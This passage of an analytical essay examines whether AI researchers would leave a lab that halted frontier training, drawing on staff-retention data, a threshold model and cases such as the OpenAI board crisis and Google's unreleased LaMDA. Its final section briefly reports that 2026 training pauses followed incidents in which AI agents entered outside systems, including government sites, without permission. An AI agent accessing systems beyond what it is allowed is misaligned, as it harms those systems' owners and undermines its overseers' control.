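The employees had money at stake too. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.

The board gave way on Tuesday night, four days after it dismissed Altman and less than two days after the letter appeared. Altman returned as chief executive. Of the directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. The share sale later went ahead.

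### How far the revolt resembles a halt

If a board imposed a halt, it could cause a similar clash. The letter accused the directors of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A board that halted training for safety would also put its mission above the company's growth, and the halt might likewise spoil a share sale.

OpenAI's board removed a popular chief executive and barely explained why. If a chief executive called a halt and gave reasons, staff would have no ousted leader to rally around. The leader's removal, the share price and the surprise all encouraged OpenAI staff to sign the letter threatening to leave, so the episode cannot show how many would have signed over a halt alone.

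Microsoft's offer was unusual as well. It was open to everyone, the same leaders would be in charge, and Microsoft already had rights to use OpenAI's technology, so employees could expect to carry on much as before with the same colleagues. After a halt, rivals would be more likely to recruit individuals and small groups, who would have to fit into someone else's research programme.

Signing the letter was also a much smaller step than leaving. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that some employees had felt pressure to sign and that few had really wanted to work at Microsoft. Nobody knows how many would have left if the board had held out.

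For a lab considering a halt, how quickly the board gave in may matter more than how many people signed. Only a handful had resigned by then. A credible threat to leave could end a halt in the same way, and there would be almost no departures to count later.

### Thinking Machines Lab loses its founders

Mira Murati briefly served as OpenAI's interim chief executive during the revolt. She left in late 2024 and took about 20 colleagues with her, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. Her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion.

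Andrew Tulloch was the first of Thinking Machines Lab's six co-founders to leave, joining Meta in autumn 2025. In January 2026, Mira Murati told a staff meeting that she had dismissed another co-founder, Barret Zoph, the company's chief technology officer. Co-founder Luke Metz and a colleague, Sam Schoenholz, resigned by Slack message during the meeting. OpenAI soon announced that it had hired all three. Two more researchers left the next day, and one of them also went to OpenAI.

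The companies gave different accounts of the dismissal. Murati reportedly cited unethical conduct, while The Decoder mentions poor performance and contact with competitors. Fidji Simo, then a senior OpenAI executive, wrote to her staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. Simo also said that OpenAI had been working on the hires for several weeks. The group had probably been discussing a move for some time before the resignations, which looked sudden to the rest of the company.

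In *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, Kahn and Goldman (2026) report that a former OpenAI researcher in touch with people at the start-up thought money was the main reason for the departures. Larger labs could also offer more computing power and shares that staff could sell sooner. Some employees had been frustrated by the lack of a clear product plan, though the same researcher said this had since improved. Capabilities researchers at a halted lab might be similarly unsure what to build.

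The departures also threatened the company's finances. Thinking Machines was trying to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, and its investors were uneasy. The former researcher suggested that Simo had seen a chance to disrupt the fundraising. If departures lower a company's valuation, they also reduce the value of the unvested equity that gives the remaining staff a reason to stay.

In July 2026, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave. She said stress and repeated illness had made the job unsustainable. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she returned to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. Her departure came six months after the January group's and had a different stated cause, so it would be a mistake to treat all four as one chain reaction.

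By then 13 of the company's 42 original employees had left, according to a Business Insider count cited in Dagens PS's *Hajpade startupen tappar medgrundare*. More than two-thirds had stayed, and the company had released its first openly available model, Inkling. The January group also split up when Zoph and Metz left OpenAI in August for different companies.

### Why departures cluster

People often leave in groups even when nobody organises it. In June 2025 the three researchers who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, all moved to Meta. Ruoming Pang moved from Apple to Meta the following month, and at least three members of his team followed him, according to Segye Ilbo. About a dozen important AI researchers and engineers left Apple that year, some for other companies.

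One researcher's departure can make others more likely to leave. Much of the work depends on a few people who know how to work together, so each departure makes the job slower and less enjoyable for those who remain. A respected colleague's resignation may also suggest that the lab's prospects are worse than its leaders admit. People who leave know whom to recommend to their new employer, and moving is less risky for someone who already has friends there.

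The sociologist Mark Granovetter described choices of this kind in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), with riots as his main example. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. A researcher with a threshold of 0 will leave even if nobody else has, and one with a threshold of 3 will stay until three colleagues have left.

### An example with ten researchers

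Suppose a team has ten researchers with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first resigns without waiting for anyone. That resignation prompts the researcher with a threshold of 1 to leave, which prompts the one with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have left.

Now suppose the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, and everyone else's is unchanged. The first researcher still resigns, but nobody is willing to go after only one departure, so the other nine stay. This team has almost the same attitudes as the original one, but it loses one person instead of all ten.

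| Team | Thresholds | Number who leave |
|---|---|---|
| First team | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Second team | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| Second team after a halt | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |
| The same, but four people would never leave | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, and four with no threshold | 6 |

A halt could change the second team's result by making everyone slightly more willing to leave. In the third row, each threshold above 0 has fallen by one. One resignation now prompts two more, those three departures prompt the next two, and this continues until all ten people have left. If the lab had asked each researcher before the halt, "Would you leave if everyone else stayed?", only one would have said yes, so the lab would have expected to lose only that person.

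The fourth row, where departures stop at six, is probably more realistic, since some people will stay whatever their colleagues do. They may believe in the halt, have a family that does not want to move, or hold too much unvested equity to give up.

The model leaves out other things that could stop departures sooner. Rivals may run out of openings for people at the team's level, and those who stay may get promotions or more say over research. At Thinking Machines, departures stopped well before the whole staff had left, though nobody outside the company knows why.

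The model also helps explain how the OpenAI letter gathered signatures so quickly. Normally employees can only guess how many colleagues are ready to leave, and the first to resign takes the largest risk. The letter let them see the number rise before anyone had to resign, and Microsoft's offer removed the worry that there would be no jobs left for those who moved last.

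## How often researchers change labs, and why

The second premise is that a halt would make many researchers want to leave. Whether that is true depends on how many leave in an ordinary year and why. Estimates of departures usually come from companies that collect public career profiles.

### How many stay for two years

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, counted how many of the main labs' hires were still there at the end of their second year. The labs had hired them between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

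| Company | Still there after two years | Departures per year | Departures from 200 people in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 12 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 19 |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 20% | 21 |

The retention figures come from SignalFire, and the departure figures are calculated from them, assuming people leave at a steady rate. The number would still vary by chance. A lab of 200 people with Anthropic's rate would typically lose about 5 to 17 of them in six months if each decided independently, and the real range is wider because departures cluster. Five extra resignations after a halt would not be enough to blame the halt, but 15 would stand out.

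SignalFire drew its data from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may be slow to update. The figures cover all employees, including recruiters and salespeople, so the rate for capabilities researchers could be higher or lower. SignalFire also helps the start-ups it invests in to hire staff, and its report advertises the database it uses to do so.

A bigger problem is that the figures are old. The last people in the sample finished their second year in early 2025, before Meta began its hiring push. SignalFire (2026) has no newer retention figures for the labs, but it puts yearly attrition at about 9% for engineers at 12 large technology companies. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) found that just over 52% of engineers across the industry stayed for four years, down from nearly 59% in 2015. That works out to about 15% leaving each year. This rate is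 higher than 9%, probably because new hires leave sooner than long-serving staff. Before the pay contest, then, frontier labs lost people about as fast as other technology companies.

### Arrivals, departures and destinations

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire thought some of this was predictable, since Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff.

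*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports more recent figures from Zeki Data, a British data company. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. At DeepMind, it counted about 12 arrivals for each departure in the second quarter of 2023 and about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, it counted 3 arrivals per departure at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

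DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures can fall without more people resigning, because it also falls when hiring slows. A lab that loses 100 people a year has a ratio of 12 if it hires 1,200 and 2 if it hires 200. A halted lab would probably stop recruiting for frontier training, so its ratio would fall sharply even if every researcher stayed. DeepMind's latest figure also covers an unfinished quarter, because Zeki compiled its data in August, when several senior people left together.

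According to Zeki, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022. If Anthropic grows from 100 such people to 252 in a year and hires 22 for each one who leaves, it loses about 7. The same calculation gives about 21 departures for OpenAI. These estimates are rough because they combine several years' growth with one year's ratio of hires to departures, but they are not far from the 11% and 18% that SignalFire's retention figures imply.

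SignalFire and Zeki give very different ratios of hires to departures for Anthropic. In August 2025, SignalFire estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were each hiring two to three engineers for every one they lost. Zeki's ratio for Anthropic is at least seven times as high. SignalFire counts all engineers while Zeki concentrates on research-heavy roles, but that difference hardly seems enough to explain the gap. The two companies roughly agree on Meta, since Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) gives SignalFire's figure as two.

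According to Zeki's data, 60% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined one of three direct competitors: 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If people leaving a halted lab did the same, most would work for a rival.

### Pay

Researchers have moved for higher pay in the past. Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026) summarises a study that tracked 42,000 American AI researchers over two decades. The best-paid 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. As the gap grew, industry attracted more younger and foreign-born researchers.

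That study concerns moves from universities into companies, where the difference in pay is huge. The difference between two frontier labs is usually smaller, and a high offer does not guarantee that a researcher will stay. Several researchers whom Meta recruited at great expense soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios.

The AI company G42 and Semafor surveyed 750 American AI professionals in late 2024. IT Brew (2025) reports that 70% called job security very important to their long-term satisfaction, slightly more than the 68% who said the same of pay. If people expected layoffs to follow a halt, they would therefore worry about their jobs as well as their shares. But most team leaders said they would consider moving for a base salary between $100,000 and $249,000, so few of them can have been frontier researchers. Only 208 of the 750 respondents worked mainly on research.

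### Computing power and work at the frontier

Labs ration the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. Shortly before Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing allocation in favour of another project, according to Mint's *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. The timing suggests that the cut was connected to his departure, but doesn't prove it.

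Frontier training runs use so many chips that halting them would free a large number for other work. Researchers who wanted to run medium-sized experiments might get more computing power than before, but those who wanted to train the next flagship model would get none.

The best survey of AI researchers' job preferences dates from 2019, before the current competition among AI labs. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, sent it to 2,325 people with AI doctorates from leading American programmes, and about 250 (11%) responded. In CSET's *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, between 64% and 70% of respondents rated each of four things as extremely important in a job: growth opportunities, professional culture, technical challenge and ownership of their research.

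A halt would remove the technical challenge that capabilities researchers were hired for, and might also take away their ownership of a project. When Meta forced a senior engineer to join a team labelling data for AI, the engineer started interviewing elsewhere, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. A halted lab could offer its researchers more interesting work than data labelling, but it would have to move many of them at once.

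### Freedom to publish

Economists have measured how much pay scientists give up for work they prefer, which is difficult because the most sought-after scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Suppose one scientist is offered $100,000 by a company that forbids publishing and $75,000 by one that allows it, and a more sought-after scientist is offered $160,000 and $120,000 for the same two jobs. Someone who saw only the $100,000 and $120,000 offers would conclude that companies pay extra to scientists who publish, although both scientists would have to take a 25% pay cut to publish.

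In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) avoided this problem by comparing several job offers made to the same person, using biologists who were finishing postdocs. Jobs with more room for open science offered lower pay, and firms that let employees publish offered 25% less on average, according to the working-paper version. The result depends critically on this within-person comparison.

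Freedom to do science could also push pay up. Williams (2015) explains in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture slides, that open science may make a firm's research more productive, and that the firm may share the gains with its scientists. Stern's result suggests that the taste for science had the stronger effect on pay among biologists.

If AI researchers have similar tastes, a lab whose work became less attractive would have to raise pay by about a third to compensate, since going from 75 to 100 is an increase of a third. Labs can afford this, and many researchers have already accepted the trade in the other direction. In the study of 42,000 researchers, those who moved to industry published less and patented more.

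Openness seems to help companies attract people more than keep them. SignalFire compared how active more than 20 technology companies were in open-source software, whose code anyone can use, with how long their engineers stayed. The more active companies attracted stronger engineers, but activity had a slightly negative correlation with how long engineers stayed (−0.27), which could easily be due to chance with so few companies.

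### Influence, mission and colleagues

Some researchers leave because they want to choose what gets built. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence, which investors valued at $5.1 billion after a $1.1 billion first funding round. Founders get money as well as control, so cases like his do not show which matters more to them. At a halted lab, capabilities researchers would have less say over new models, though they might gain some say over when and how training resumed.

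People can also resign over a lab's mission. In 2026 several DeepMind employees left over contracts that let the American military use Google's models in classified settings. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, said senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign, and he resigned when it did. Research engineer Sofia Liguori and AI researcher Andreas Kirsch left in October, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. In April, about 600 employees had signed a petition against classified military work, far more than are known to have resigned. Some current and former staff feared that speaking publicly could harm their careers, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*, so others may have left without giving their reasons.

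These people left because they thought their lab was doing something harmful. A halt for safety would give people with similar concerns less reason to leave, and might attract some from elsewhere. But someone who believes that the best way to make AI safe is to build it first could see it as a betrayal of the mission.

Some people at DeepMind followed a departing colleague, as others had at Apple. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel joined Anthropic soon after John Jumper, with whom they had worked on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In the CSET survey, American citizens mentioned colleagues more often than international researchers did, and international researchers were more concerned about salary and immigration. A researcher whose visa depends on an employer may hesitate to resign, whatever the lab does.

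### Fear that skills will lose value

Some researchers already fear that automation will weaken their bargaining power. Even wealthy engineers worry about losing their earnings. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser, told Axios that clients with large shareholdings often ask what would happen if their earnings changed.

A halt would also make researchers worry about falling behind. Training methods change with each generation of models, and someone who has not trained one for two years may know only outdated techniques. Nobody has measured how quickly this would happen. This worry would grow with the length of the halt and be worst for people whose main skill is running the largest training jobs.

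### Google in 2026

Google did not halt frontier training, but several of its best-known researchers left in 2026 while the company was behind its rivals. Jumper and Shazeer announced their exits within a day of each other in June. According to Teleborsa's *Fuga di cervelli dall'intelligenza artificiale di Mountain View* (2026), the next departures came on 5 August, when chief scientist Jeff Dean left after 27 years to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The same day, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis stopped running the lab and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist.

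By then Google had missed June and July launch dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro, a planned model in its main series, and had postponed Gemini 4 twice, according to *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖圆, 2026). Three current and two former employees told Nolan that frustration over Google's position in the AI race had contributed to the departures. They also blamed low morale, rivals' cash offers and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

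Other complaints were about the work itself. DeepMind had long been known for open-ended science, but Google increasingly directed it towards improving and selling Gemini. One former engineer told Nolan that staff who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". In 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a stricter review of papers and a six-month embargo on publishing some generative AI research.

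Zeki's researchers suggested that the publication rules had weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. That may be true, but the rules do not explain where people went, because Anthropic, the most common destination, does not publish the details of how it trains its models either.

The Week's *Google* (2026) quotes a New York Times reporter who attributed Dean's departure to venture funding and the chance to run his own company. Alphabet invested in that company, Discovery Loop, and Google's cloud business supplies its computing power, so Google kept a stake in the work after he left.

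Some figures that seem to show an exodus are less striking on closer inspection. Of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors, 13 have left DeepMind. The paper appeared in 2021, so about 11% left each year, which is close to DeepMind's ordinary rate. If DeepMind hired two people for every one who left, it also gained specialists in large language models and multimodal systems (which handle images and sound as well as text), about 31 for every 19 it lost. Zeki reported a net loss because these specialists made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners.

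DeepMind employees say that being at a lab that was behind made them want to leave, and a halted lab would fall behind too. But people may feel differently about a lab that falls behind by choice, for a reason they accept, than about one that misses its deadlines. The researchers who disliked DeepMind's focus on Gemini also wanted time and computing power for long-term science, which a halt to frontier training could give them.

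### The comparison a researcher makes

A researcher with an offer from a rival can set a yearly gain against a one-off cost. She leaves if:

**years the gain lasts × yearly gain from the rival's job > cost of moving**

A researcher's yearly gain from moving to a rival lab is the difference in pay plus the amount of pay she would give up each year for the rival's work, computing power, influence and colleagues. Her losses from moving include unvested equity that the rival does not replace, any period when her contract bars her from starting, and the months she needs to become productive again.

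When two labs offer similar pay and work, a researcher gains almost nothing per year by moving, so she stays. A halt at her lab increases the gain, because only the rival still offers frontier work. If the two labs would be equally attractive again once training resumed, the gain would last only as long as the halt.

Suppose she earns $1.6 million a year at either lab and, like Stern's biologists, would give up 25% of her pay for the work she prefers. Each year of the halt then costs her $400,000. If moving costs $500,000, she is better off leaving only if she expects the halt to last more than 15 months. A two-week halt would cost her about $15,000. If her lab still allowed small experiments and this halved her yearly loss, the break-even length would rise to 30 months.

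A fall in the share price would make moving cheaper. If $400,000 of the $500,000 is in unvested shares and they lose 40% of their value, moving would cost her $340,000, and a halt of only about 10 months would justify it. If the rival also replaced her shares at their old price, the extra pay could make leaving worthwhile however short the halt was. If she feared losing her skills, each further year of the halt would be worse for her than the one before.

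Now suppose she thinks the halt is equally likely to last six months or three years. She can wait six months and leave only if it continues, so the average length of 21 months isn't necessarily a reason to leave at once, even though it is above her 15-month limit.

| Choice | Cost if the halt lasts six months | Cost if it lasts three years | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave now | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
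| Stay throughout | $200,000 | $1,200,000 | $700,000 |
| Wait six months, then leave if the halt continues | $200,000 | $700,000 | $450,000 |

On average, a researcher does best to wait, provided that her offer from a rival lab stays open. If she expects the offer to disappear, because rivals have filled their teams or AI has made her skills less valuable, she does better to leave now. If most researchers at the lab expect their offers to stay open, few will resign when it announces the halt, but many could leave together six months later if training has not resumed.

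## Google's unreleased chatbot and the researchers who left

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in late 2021, after the company repeatedly refused to release a chatbot they had helped build. A year later OpenAI's ChatGPT was a worldwide success, and in 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought both men back. Their departure is the best-known case of a lab losing researchers because it was cautious. But Google was cautious about releasing the chatbot, and it kept training larger versions throughout.

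### Meena

De Freitas, a Brazilian-born engineer who worked on YouTube, started the chatbot around 2018 as a side project. Google encouraged employees to spend a fifth of their time on their own ideas. In a 2023 podcast interview, No Priors' *Your AI Friends Have Awoken*, Shazeer recalled that because De Freitas had few staff, he recruited colleagues to help during that time and asked people for their computing allocations.

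Google announced the chatbot, then called Meena, in January 2020. It had 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) described a test in which raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena scored 79% and people scored 86%. MIT Technology Review reported that Mitsuku, a prize-winning rival, scored 56%.

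According to the post, Google would not yet offer outsiders a demonstration because of safety and bias challenges, but it might share the model in the coming months to help other researchers. De Freitas signed the post as Daniel Adiwardana, using another part of his surname. His signature is weak evidence that he agreed with the explanation, since employees can hardly contradict their company on its own blog.

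*How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Fox Business, reports that the team wanted at least a limited release. OpenAI had done this with GPT-2, an early language model, by giving a version to researchers before the public. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Google's chatbot until 2020, said the company's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet their AI principles on safety and fairness. Google had adopted those principles in 2018, around the time employees protested against its work on military drones. Some staff also worried about a repeat of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into supporting Hitler in 2016.

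### LaMDA

Shazeer, who joined the project later, was one of the eight people who wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. The team moved the chatbot to much larger models and renamed it LaMDA. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) reported in *LaMDA* that the largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and took 57.7 days to train on 1,024 specialised chips.

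De Freitas and Shazeer pushed Google to give outside researchers access, then to build the chatbot into Google Assistant, its voice assistant, and later to offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team tested LaMDA on users' questions, but executives went no further. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, played two recorded conversations on stage in which LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane, but the public still could not talk to it.

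Google had both commercial and ethical reasons for holding back. Current and former employees told the Journal that a string of AI controversies had made executives wary that a public demonstration might hurt the company's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of its revenue. The safety concerns had some basis too. Even after extra training, LaMDA scored below human level on safety, and when it played Mount Everest, about 30% of its responses contained facts that raters could not trace to a known source. It is hard to say which concern weighed more, because a chatbot that insulted or misled people would have harmed both them and Google.

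By 2021 both men were planning to leave. Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but did not promise to release it. They left late that year and in November incorporated Character Technologies, whose service, Character.AI, lets people talk to invented or famous characters.

### Shazeer's reasons

De Freitas and Shazeer declined to speak to the Journal, but Shazeer has described his reasons elsewhere. In the No Priors interview, he guessed that Google had weighed the risk of a product that could say anything against what it stood to gain. He was blunter in *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), a conversation published by one of his investors, where he complained of "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun".

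He also wanted to train much larger models. He thought the biggest improvement would come from spending $1 billion or even $1 trillion on them instead of $1 million, and that nobody would pay for this until someone had demonstrated a hugely valuable use. A popular chatbot could have demonstrated one, so by blocking the release Google was also delaying the larger models.

Shazeer was running a start-up when he gave these interviews, so he had an interest in presenting Google as slow. But people who had heard the two men complain at Google told the Journal much the same, which makes the blocked release a well-supported motive. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) also reports that Shazeer is the suspected author of an anonymous memo, written before he left, that called Google too bureaucratic and risk-averse. He did not mention pay as a reason,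 though founders can become far richer than employees.

### The return and the second departure

Google rehired Character.AI's founders in an August 2024 acqui-hire. Cai (2024) reported in *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* that Google also received a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's models. Most of the staff stayed at Character.AI under an interim chief executive, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*.

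Kruppa and Thomas (2024) reported in *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius* that Character.AI had begun to struggle by then. Futurism relayed the Journal's finding that people widely saw Shazeer's return as the main reason for Google's payment. He reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars from it. But the deal also bought out investors, at a $2.5 billion valuation according to The Edge Malaysia (2024), so the $2.7 billion was not paid for Shazeer alone.

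Google had become much more eager to release AI products. International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer* reports that co-founder Sergey Brin, who played a key role in rehiring Shazeer, said the company had been too timid. Shazeer told Fast Company that Google had the most brilliant researchers in the world and that returning the technology to the company was the right thing to do.

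Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's technical leaders, stayed for less than two years. On 18 June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI, calling it a difficult decision, according to Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026). Kahn noted that he had given no public reason and thought money was an unlikely motive for someone already so rich, even though OpenAI was expected to list its shares.

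His second departure makes the first harder to interpret. In 2026 Google was releasing the models he worked on, had given him a senior role and had made him very rich, and he still left. Perhaps the blocked release was only one of several frustrations in 2021. Or perhaps his reasons in 2026 were entirely different, since OpenAI was by then far larger than it had been in 2021.

### Other researchers who left Google

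PYMNTS's *End of an Era at Google DeepMind* reports that all eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by 2023, when the last of them, Llion Jones, went to start a company. Their departure dates and next steps suggest that they left for more varied reasons than Google's failure to use its own invention.

| Who left | When | Next step | Could a blocked chatbot explain it? |
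|---|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | 2017 | Co-founded NEAR | No, he left before the chatbot existed |
| Aidan Gomez | By 2019 | Co-founded Cohere | Unlikely, since Google had not yet announced Meena |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | 2021 | Co-founded Inceptive, which designs medicines | Unlikely, since he changed fields |
| Łukasz Kaiser | 2021 | Joined OpenAI | Possibly |
| Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar | 2021 | Co-founded Adept | Possibly |
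| Noam Shazeer | 2021 | Co-founded Character.AI | Yes, by his own account |
| Llion Jones | 2023 | Co-founded Sakana AI | Unlikely, since Google had by then released a chatbot |

Seven of the eight founded companies, so the wish to run one is a better general explanation than a blocked release. At DeepMind's ordinary rate of about 12% a year, four of any eight researchers would leave within six years. These eight were also far more famous than most, which made it easier to raise money. Gomez was an intern when he worked on the paper. The founders did not always stay independent for long. Vaswani later started Essential AI, and Nvidia hired the team behind it in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

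Imagen, Google's image generator, is a closer parallel. Google published a paper on it in May 2022 but released neither the code nor a public demonstration, citing the risk of misuse. Four Imagen researchers, Mohammad Norouzi, William Chan, Chitwan Saharia and Jonathan Ho, later founded Ideogram, which launched its own image generator in August 2023. They may have left because Google withheld Imagen, but it is equally possible that they saw investors pouring money into image generators and wanted to own a company.

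The LaMDA team is a better test of how far the frustration spread. The LaMDA paper appeared in January 2022, about two months after Character's founding. It lists 60 authors and marks those who had left Google since doing the work. Only De Freitas and Shazeer are marked, so almost everyone who had worked on the blocked chatbot was still at Google when the paper came out. Others may have left later, and Shazeer has said that Character.AI hired some people he knew from Google.

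### If Google had agreed to a demonstration

Google could have granted the smallest request, access for outside researchers, at little risk to its reputation. That would have answered the complaint that nobody outside could see the work, and probably kept both men for a while. But Shazeer wanted to reach billions of users and then spend enormous sums on larger models, so a small demonstration might soon have led to another dispute.

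Giving De Freitas and Shazeer other work would probably have done less to keep them. De Freitas had wanted to build chatbots since childhood, and Pichai's offer to let them continue with LaMDA had already failed. More staff and computing power might have appealed to Shazeer in particular, though nothing suggests Google offered either.

Keeping the two researchers would not have prevented Google's larger setback. OpenAI built ChatGPT without them, and Google would still have had no public chatbot when it appeared. Fortune (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis described 2023 as a wake-up call for Google. Most of the damage came from Google's decision not to release its chatbot, and the two departures added to it.

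Google's caution also looks worse because ChatGPT succeeded. Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft's AI business, claims that Google nearly launched LaMDA before ChatGPT, as Kelly reported for the technology site ITPro. If an early release of LaMDA had caused a scandal like Tay's, people might now think Google was right to refuse De Freitas and Shazeer. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, it soon had to limit conversation length because some replies were unhinged.

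### What carries over to a halt in training

Google kept training models but withheld its chatbot, whereas a lab that halted frontier training could still release and improve products based on its existing models. Researchers who mainly want people to use their work would therefore have less to complain about than De Freitas did, but those who want to train ever larger models would have more. Shazeer wanted both, so he would probably have disliked a long halt even at a lab that released everything it had.

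Shazeer also disagreed with the reason for waiting. He wanted to push the technology ahead at once rather than spend five years solving every problem first. When Sarah Wang, the investor who interviewed him, asked whether he feared that AI would destroy the world, he joked that there should be a global pause of about four months, until his company had enough chips to train its own model. Researchers who think a danger is real may be more patient, but a lab would struggle to persuade people like Shazeer that it was halting for safety if they suspected it was protecting its brand.

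The length of the delay matters for a halt too. The team had been asking for a release since about 2020, and the two men left only in late 2021, after nothing had changed. Researchers might likewise wait for a while before leaving a lab whose halt had no clear end. Google put the chatbot through many reviews, but neither Shazeer nor the Journal mentions a test it could have passed to earn a release. A lab that published its conditions for resuming training would give its researchers something to work towards, provided they believed the lab would keep its word.

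Researchers who left a lab in 2021 could more easily continue their work on their own. Shazeer said that the model Character.AI was running in 2023 had cost about $2 million in computing to train. Frontier models now cost far more, so most people leaving a halted lab would have to join an established rival. A few could raise enough to start their own company, as David Silver did with $1.1 billion.

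Google's 2024 deal may have made leaving more attractive. Shazeer left, built a company with investors' money, and returned as a vice president with a fortune. Few researchers could expect the same, but anyone considering a start-up at a lab that had halted frontier training would know that their old employer might one day pay to rehire them.

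## What staff did during the training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some frontier training in 2026. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which AI agents got into outside systems without permission. The pauses are the nearest thing to a direct test of whether researchers leave a lab that halts. There appears to be no report of a capabilities researcher leaving either company because of them, but each lasted only weeks, and researchers had several reasons to stay until training resumed.

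### What each lab stopped

| Lab | What it stopped | When | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Not known |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Reported 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
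| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | November to January | At least six weeks |

Press accounts differ on how much OpenAI's August pause covered. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, described it as partial, while CNA's *Altman tells staff OpenAI is open to slowing AI development* reported that OpenAI had paused much of its model development. The difference matters because people whose runs continued had no new reason to leave. OpenAI's "Path to Astra" (September 2026) gives 28 August as the date when the largest run could go ahead.

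The September pause was broader. Exame (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, after 11 days, implying that the pause began on 20 September. But *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story published by KQED, says the company decided to halt development on 25 September. OpenAI may have stopped a single run on 20 September and the rest five days later, in which case many researchers lost only about six days.

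OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, outsiders could have believed that frontier training was still paused. A rival's recruiter might have overestimated how restless OpenAI's staff were, since the staff knew that work had resumed.

During its summer pause, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026). It also stopped using higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings for reinforcement learning.

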